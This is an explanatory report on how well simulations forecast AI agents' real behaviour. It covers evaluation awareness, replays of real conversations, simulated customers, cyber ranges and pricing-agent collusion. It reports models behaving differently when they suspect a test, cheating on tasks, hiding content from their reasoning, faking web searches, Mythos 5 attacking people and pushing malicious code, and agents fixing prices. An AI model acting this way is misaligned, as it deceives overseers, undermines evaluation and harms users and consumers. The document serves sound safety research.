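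Let q be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test. If it misbehaves at a rate r₁ when it suspects one and r₀ when it doesn't, its overall rate is

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀.

In an invented example, an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test (r₁) and in 20% when it does not (r₀). If it suspects a test in 99% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones, it misbehaves in about 1.2% of simulated runs and 19% of real ones. The real rate is then about 16 times the forecast, even if every simulated account and colleague responds exactly as in reality. Running more simulations would not correct this error.

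There is no error if r₁ and r₀ are equal. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but never consider the question on its own, or it may consider the question and then act as it would have anyway. Separate evidence is needed to show that a model can recognise a test, that it considers the question unprompted, and that it changes its behaviour as a result.

### Recognising a test when asked

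Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying past conversations, also measured how easily a model can recognise ordinary tests. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified were from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

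These figures probably overstate how well an agent recognises a test while it works. The question itself raises the possibility of a test, and the model had the whole record, whereas a working agent has only the record so far. Exam questions also look very different from ordinary chat, so the same model might do much worse at distinguishing a careful copy of an office from the real one.

Leaving out safety training probably wouldn't stop models from recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models and compared successive training stages of one family, Olmo. Evaluation awareness was present before the models learned to follow instructions, grew during fine-tuning on example answers, then stayed about the same.

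### Suspicion that a model raises itself

Models can recognise tests much more often than they mention them. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The figure was 1.2% for tests of cheating and 0.018% for real conversations. They found none in the tests of programming and mathematics, although the model recognised nearly all of those as tests when asked.

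The rate was much higher for a newer model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of several models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, though it did not necessarily believe that it was. Anthropic's guidance for Claude allows the model to say that it suspects a test, but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real.

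Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to a measure of changed behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card contains almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

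Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable sign of what a model has worked out. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that stops mentioning tests may therefore still suspect that it is being tested. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking any measure of evaluation awareness, including one based on internal states, requires data from deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release.

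An agent that suspects a test could also tell the others in its group. If eight agents each had an independent 26.8% chance of suspecting a test, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.732⁸, or about 92%. A multi-agent test may therefore have to be more realistic than a single-agent test to keep suspicion equally rare.

### Experiments that change the belief

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes giving Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

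Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest across a larger set of such traps, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a flaw, and peralice concludes that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. A developer who compared the two models only on the traps would probably have overestimated how much they differ in honesty.

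Researchers can also steer a model by directly changing its internal activity. They find a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as being in a test, and strengthen or weaken it while the model works. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that weakening evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and strengthening it reduced such behaviour. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Hobbhahn, suppressing a pattern for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more.

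*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that reports a moderate rise in misbehaviour after researchers suppressed one pattern that separates tests from conversations. The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 normally did, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. However, steering can affect more than test recognition. A pattern for suspicious content may also help a model detect a fraudulent request, so suppressing it could increase harmful behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

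These experiments suggest that agents behave better when they suspect a test, but in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. They looked at how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. The sim-to-real gap here is negative, so the tests make the agents look less safe than they are.

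Telling these models that they were in a test made no significant difference to the results, but telling them what the test measured did. A correct description moved the results substantially in one direction, and a wrong one moved them in the other. The gap between the two was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that finds a locked folder might break in because it thinks the test measures persistence, when in a real office it would have asked for access.

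This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2. The line that peralice added also described what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked as a hint about good behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 was given the same line and its behaviour hardly changed.

Belief in a test can also accompany harmful behaviour. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated their July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed, so its belief in a simulation can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important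 evidence even when a model thinks the situation is simulated.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Steering the newer models to suppress evaluation awareness could help settle this. If their attacks then returned, better training would be a less convincing explanation.

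### Software with no concept of a test

Evaluation awareness is no reason to distrust simulations of simple controllers or Q-learning programs. A pricing program whose only input is the last round's prices will respond the same way to the same prices, whether the market is real or simulated. It can still overfit to a simulator's quirks, as the robots that slid along walls did, but a more accurate simulator would remove that problem.

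The problem is more serious for simulations with language models, such as war games and the vending-machine cartels. In the vending-machine simulations, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that fixing prices was acceptable because the market was simulated. However, this reasoning doesn't establish that the model would have refused to fix prices in a real market.

### Replaying real use

One remedy is to build the test from real use, so that it contains few artificial clues. Williams and colleagues do this in five steps:

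1. They take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They delete everything that followed and have the new model write the next reply.
3. They search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that they haven't seen before.
4. They fix the rules for recognising each kind and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
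5. After release, they apply the same rules to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models, with identifying details removed. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.38% it gave for real conversations.

The forecasts distinguished common from rare misbehaviour well. Across 60 comparisons (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

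The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the replay software and the real product caused most of the large errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

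For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its advantage was clearer among the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better for 8 of 11. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will change, so the replay is still useful as a warning.

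Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Neither version is suitable for very rare failures, which may not appear even in a million replayed conversations.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of replay among the company's current methods. OpenAI also builds tests from failures seen in real use, and reports that improving a model on those tests made it behave more safely after deployment. Such tests can guide training but, like other tests built to provoke failures, can't directly forecast how often failures will occur.

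### Why replay is harder with several agents

The chat replay stops after one reply, so the rest of the recorded conversation doesn't have to fit the new reply. But an office agent may take hundreds of steps, and each needs a believable response from files, websites and other tools. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate those responses, with help from a copy of the original code, records of past tool use and read-only access to online services. They asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, though a stronger model might still notice a difference.

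Another agent is harder to imitate than a file. Suppose a recording shows agent A proposing a minimum price, agent B refusing, and A then cutting its prices. The developer replaces B with a new model, which accepts. A's recorded price cut was a response to the refusal, so the rest of the recording is now invalid, just as replayed traffic becomes invalid once the tested car takes a different path. Even a small chance of a changed reply adds up over a long exchange. If each new message has a 10% chance of changing the next agent's reply, a recording has only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of still being valid after 20 messages.

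To continue past that point, the developer has to run A as well, with the same model, instructions, memory and tools. If A belongs to another company, the developer has to guess most of these, and the guesses may bring back the artificial clues that replay was meant to remove. Replacing every agent at once causes another problem, because the replay begins in a situation that the old agents created and the new ones might never have reached.

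Replay still works for single decisions. Researchers can use it to estimate how often a new agent would accept a price-fixing offer or join an attack that others have already begun, much as Andon Labs estimated how often different models would repeat one radio station's mistake. A company that controls all the agents can also restore their memories and computers to a recorded moment and let the whole group continue. For example, OpenAI could do this from the moment an agent first found the message board to estimate how many others would join. To estimate how often agents would create such a board, it would need to start many runs from a point before the board existed.

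## Which kinds of fidelity matter most

A developer who has to guess how another company's agent works needs to know which wrong guesses would distort the forecast. The developer can test this by changing one feature of the simulation and running it again. If removing a private chat channel halves the number of cartels, the simulation has to model that channel accurately. This experiment shows how sensitive the forecast is to the channel, but only results from the real system can show which version predicts better. Researchers now have real-world results for checking simulated customers. They have run many sensitivity experiments on simulated rivals but have hardly any real-world results to compare them with.

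### Simulated and real customers

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with the people, but did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer. It reached 77.8% with the most helpful models, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how often the agent succeeds with people. The simulated customers also wrote differently. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of the people's.

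Average success rates can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers also calculate a calibration error. They sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and compute

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |simulated success rate − real success rate|.

When different groups of people were compared with each other, this error was about 8 percentage points. Among the simulated customers, GPT-4o had the lowest error, at 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 points. GPT-5.1 gave a less accurate forecast than GPT-4o even though it scored higher on the index of resemblance to human users.

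*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulation can come close to the real average success rate while being far off for tasks of a particular difficulty. The study used 18 retail tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. An agent running GPT-4o had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer at the hardest level and succeeded in all five at the easiest. Its simulated success rate averaged 50% across the levels. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, about 5 points lower, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where its simulated rate was 0%, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

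Part of that error is probably luck. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a true success rate of 10% or 20% on it, so even a perfect simulated customer would show some calibration error with only five attempts.

The simulation also predicted results better for some people than for others. Speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6% and a calibration error of 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the figures were 39.4% and 20.3 points. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

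Making simulated customers more lifelike doesn't reliably make the forecast more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt on 50 tasks to correct the differences they had found. Some habits moved closer to those of real people, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), with one model, Llama, the plain simulated customer came closer to the human success rate than any version with extra information about users. The paper recommends measuring agreement on outcomes directly instead of assuming that it follows from natural conversation. Extra information does seem to help with other measures. Zhou and colleagues cite Dou and colleagues (2025), who found that simulated users with profiles agreed better with human ratings.

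Even a perfect simulated customer wouldn't correct a bad definition of success. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study judged that 70.6% of the conversations automatically scored as failures had succeeded. They judged that a third of those scored as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

### A network that nobody defends

Many cyberattack tests leave out the defender. These tests run in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which agents practise attack or defence.

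*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the sim-to-real gap for computer networks into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the simulated and real networks, including their computers, ordinary users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when a developer turns the network into a task that an agent can learn, by deciding what the agent observes, what it can do, what earns a reward, and how to divide a continuous stream of events into steps.

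An exact copy of a company's network can still give a bad forecast if the simulation tells a defending agent things that no real monitoring tool could reliably supply, such as that an intruder controls a certain computer. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation. An agent that depends on it may do well in the test but badly on the real network. Many cyber ranges also make attackers and defenders take turns, whereas a real attacker doesn't wait for a scan to finish. Hicks and colleagues advise developers who keep the turns to test how much turn-taking affects the agent's behaviour. Their framework comes from a workshop with 25 specialists, so it is a good list of things to check but doesn't measure which of them matter most.

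AISI's hardest range shows how a missing defender affects a result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true success rate in that range is probably at least 78%, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

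That rate applies only to a network where nobody responds to an attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team a long time to notice the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's next version will test separately whether a model can get into the network from outside and what it can do once inside.

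Not all the missing features made the task easier, since the lack of cloud services and real users made the range smaller but also left fewer ways in. AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than this test showed. The result is strong evidence that they can break into a hardened network, but it gives little indication of how often they would succeed against one with an alert security team. The ranking of models could also change against such a team, because a fast attacker that sets off many alarms isn't penalised when nobody responds to them. AISI made a similar point about its earlier ranges, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

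In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without a defender to measure the difference it made. In networks of 6 and 30 computers, the attacking agent reached every target when nobody defended them and none against the best defensive set-up. In a simulated business network, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the number of computers lost by 45%. A smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster but locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defender. A simulation therefore needs a defender roughly as capable as the real one. The fall from 100% to 0% is hard to dismiss, although the researchers include makers of cyber ranges and security agents, who have an interest in showing that defenders matter.

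The penalties assigned to each side's actions can also change which agent scores best. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared defenders over 134 simulated attacks. The Vejde agent had the lowest penalties from attacks but the highest from its own defensive actions. A variant of it got the best overall score, largely because it had lower penalties for defence. A hospital that would lose far more from a successful attack than the simulation assumed might be better off with the original Vejde.

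### Changing the rivals

Pricing simulations let researchers change one feature of a market at a time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient language-model agents charged 36% more than the competitive price with three sellers, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. A digital twin that left out one of four sellers would therefore overstate the price rise about threefold. In another comparison, giving the sellers unequal access to data reduced the price rise from 22% to 7%. Pairs of agents that pursued only immediate profit charged close to the competitive price.

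The same study put language-model agents in a market with Q-learning programs. The mixed group did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed near the competitive level. According to the study, this is because the Q-learning programs can't interpret the other agents' attempts to coordinate. The short run may also have contributed, because Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. A longer experiment could show whether mixing the two kinds of agents prevents collusion or only delays it.

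Mixing different language models has a less consistent effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulated markets with four sellers and compared mixtures of models with markets in which every seller ran the same one. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two sellers running GPT were enough to stop prices from settling in any market, whereas prices settled as reliably with mixtures of the other three models as with copies of one model. A developer forecasting collusion therefore needs to know which models the rivals use, not just that they differ.

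The mix of models also affected who profited. One model kept its price high while its partners charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, and it earned the least of the three collusive models. A test with four copies of that model could predict the high price correctly and still overestimate what its owner would earn in a mixed market.

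Experiments that change only the length of a run are rarer, and the simulated town in Nepal is the best example so far. Evidence on communication is also limited, because Anthropic's account of its pricing agents leaves out the profit margins needed to measure the private channel's effect.

### Comparing the kinds of fidelity

The table compares these results with those from robots, war games and other tests. Its last column rates the evidence that each feature changes a forecast. This evidence is often stronger than the evidence about which setting of the feature matches reality.

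| Kind of fidelity | Best evidence | Predictions affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and timing | Ending wall-sliding and removing movement error raised the correlation with real robots' success from 0.18 to 0.844 | Rankings and rates for physical agents | Strong for robots, with real trials |
| What agents observe | A game-playing agent's score fell from 11.6 to 0.02 when it had to use a camera and an emulated keyboard | Whether an agent can do the task at all, and how often | Strong for agents with cameras, moderate for pricing agents |
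| Behaviour of other agents and people | An agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, as Zhou and colleagues found | Rates, especially for particular groups of users | Strong for customer service, moderate for cyberattacks |
| Incentives and costs | Short-sighted pricing agents hardly colluded in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Whether agents collude or escalate, and how often | Moderate, from simulations only |
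| Communication channels and rules | Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel | Whether agents make explicit agreements | Moderate for possibility, weak for rates |
| Mix of models | Two GPT sellers out of four kept prices from settling in *Who Leads and Who Collects* | Collusion rates and who profits | Moderate, from simulations only |
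| Duration and scale | The correlation between early and later wealth fell from 0.964 after two weeks to 0.832 after 12 in the simulated town | Rates and long-term rankings | Moderate for scale, weak for duration |

These results allow a partial test of the hypothesis that accurate behaviour and incentives matter more than visual detail for predicting collusion and escalation.

The hypothesis is well supported for software that sets prices. Prompts, patience, access to data and the choice of rivals all changed simulated prices substantially, while visual detail can't affect an agent that receives only numbers and text. Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations fits this pattern, but they couldn't observe the software directly, and the other results come from comparing one simulation with another. This evidence shows that a developer needs to simulate incentives accurately, but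 it doesn't show that doing so is enough to predict prices correctly.

For military escalation, the hypothesis is mostly an inference. Elbaum and Panter changed a prompt, and League and Dawson changed one side's goal. Their results suggest that goals and instructions strongly affect the forecast. Nobody can check which goals and instructions would produce an accurate forecast without real crises involving such agents to compare it with.

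Physical detail can decide the result when agents detect each other with sensors. To predict how often Waymo's cars would honk at one another in a car park, for example, a simulation would need to model the cars' positions and what their sensors could detect, as well as the honking rule. In the test-track collision, the car was slow to detect the dummy pedestrian, so a more realistic model of the pedestrian's decisions would not have revealed the fault.

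Timing can matter even to agents that never see an image. In the simple cartel model, a delay in noticing price cuts can alone prevent collusion. In *SimVerity*, whether the lamps passed or failed depended on a fraction of a second. Asking whether a detail changes what an agent observes, can do or stands to gain is therefore more useful than asking whether it is physical or behavioural.

### Checking a testbed against a real release

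In their 2025 guide to multi-agent risks, Reid and colleagues warn that a risk assessment can be valid in one respect but not another. It may give consistent results without measuring what it claims to measure or matching what happens in the real world. They don't think any single test can establish validity, because researchers understand language models so poorly, so they recommend combining several kinds of evidence and increasing the agents' exposure to the real world in stages.

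Their guide covers agents that one organisation controls, and focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. It therefore leaves out competitive markets and gives little help with agents that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Combining evidence from several methods also helps little if the methods share the same errors, as the two smart-home simulators did. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

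Suppose a company wants to sell pricing agents to competing shops in 200 towns. It should first state the decision the testbed will inform, such as whether to sell to both of two competing shops. It also needs a measurable outcome, such as the share of towns where prices rise more than 5% within a year compared with similar towns without the agents. A testbed good enough for this decision may still be useless for predicting each shop's profit.

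The company should then hold back some of its real data to test the twin. If it builds the twin from price records in 150 towns, it can use the other 50 to check whether the twin reproduces prices that were not used to build it. Holding back whole towns is better than holding back random days, because prices on neighbouring days are so similar that a test on random days would be too easy. This check can catch a twin that fits only the towns it was built from, but it can't show how the market will respond to the new agents.

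Next, the company should vary the features it is unsure about. With seven uncertain features and two plausible values for each, there are 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Changing one feature at a time would take only eight set-ups, but would miss features that matter only together, such as a message channel and a rival willing to use it. If the forecast moves from 3% to 40% of towns when the rival's model changes, but only from 10% to 12% when price updates arrive later, the company should focus on finding out which models its rivals use.

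Before the release, the company should register its forecast with a date, a range, the version of the agents and the rule for counting a price rise. Otherwise it could adjust the simulator or the rule afterwards until the forecast matched the outcome. If it expects price rises in 10% of towns and releases the agents in 40 towns, it should usually see rises in one to eight of them. A result in that range would be enough to reject a forecast of 40%, but not to distinguish 10% from 15%.

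The company should release its agents in stages, each covering whole towns chosen at random. If it began by supplying one shop in each town, it might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the agents were safe to sell to everyone. Pricing software had no effect on margins when only one of two competing German petrol stations adopted it. The company might also need to wait a year or more, since the German margins were slow to rise. Customers could be overcharged in the meantime, so the company should decide in advance what price rise would end the trial.
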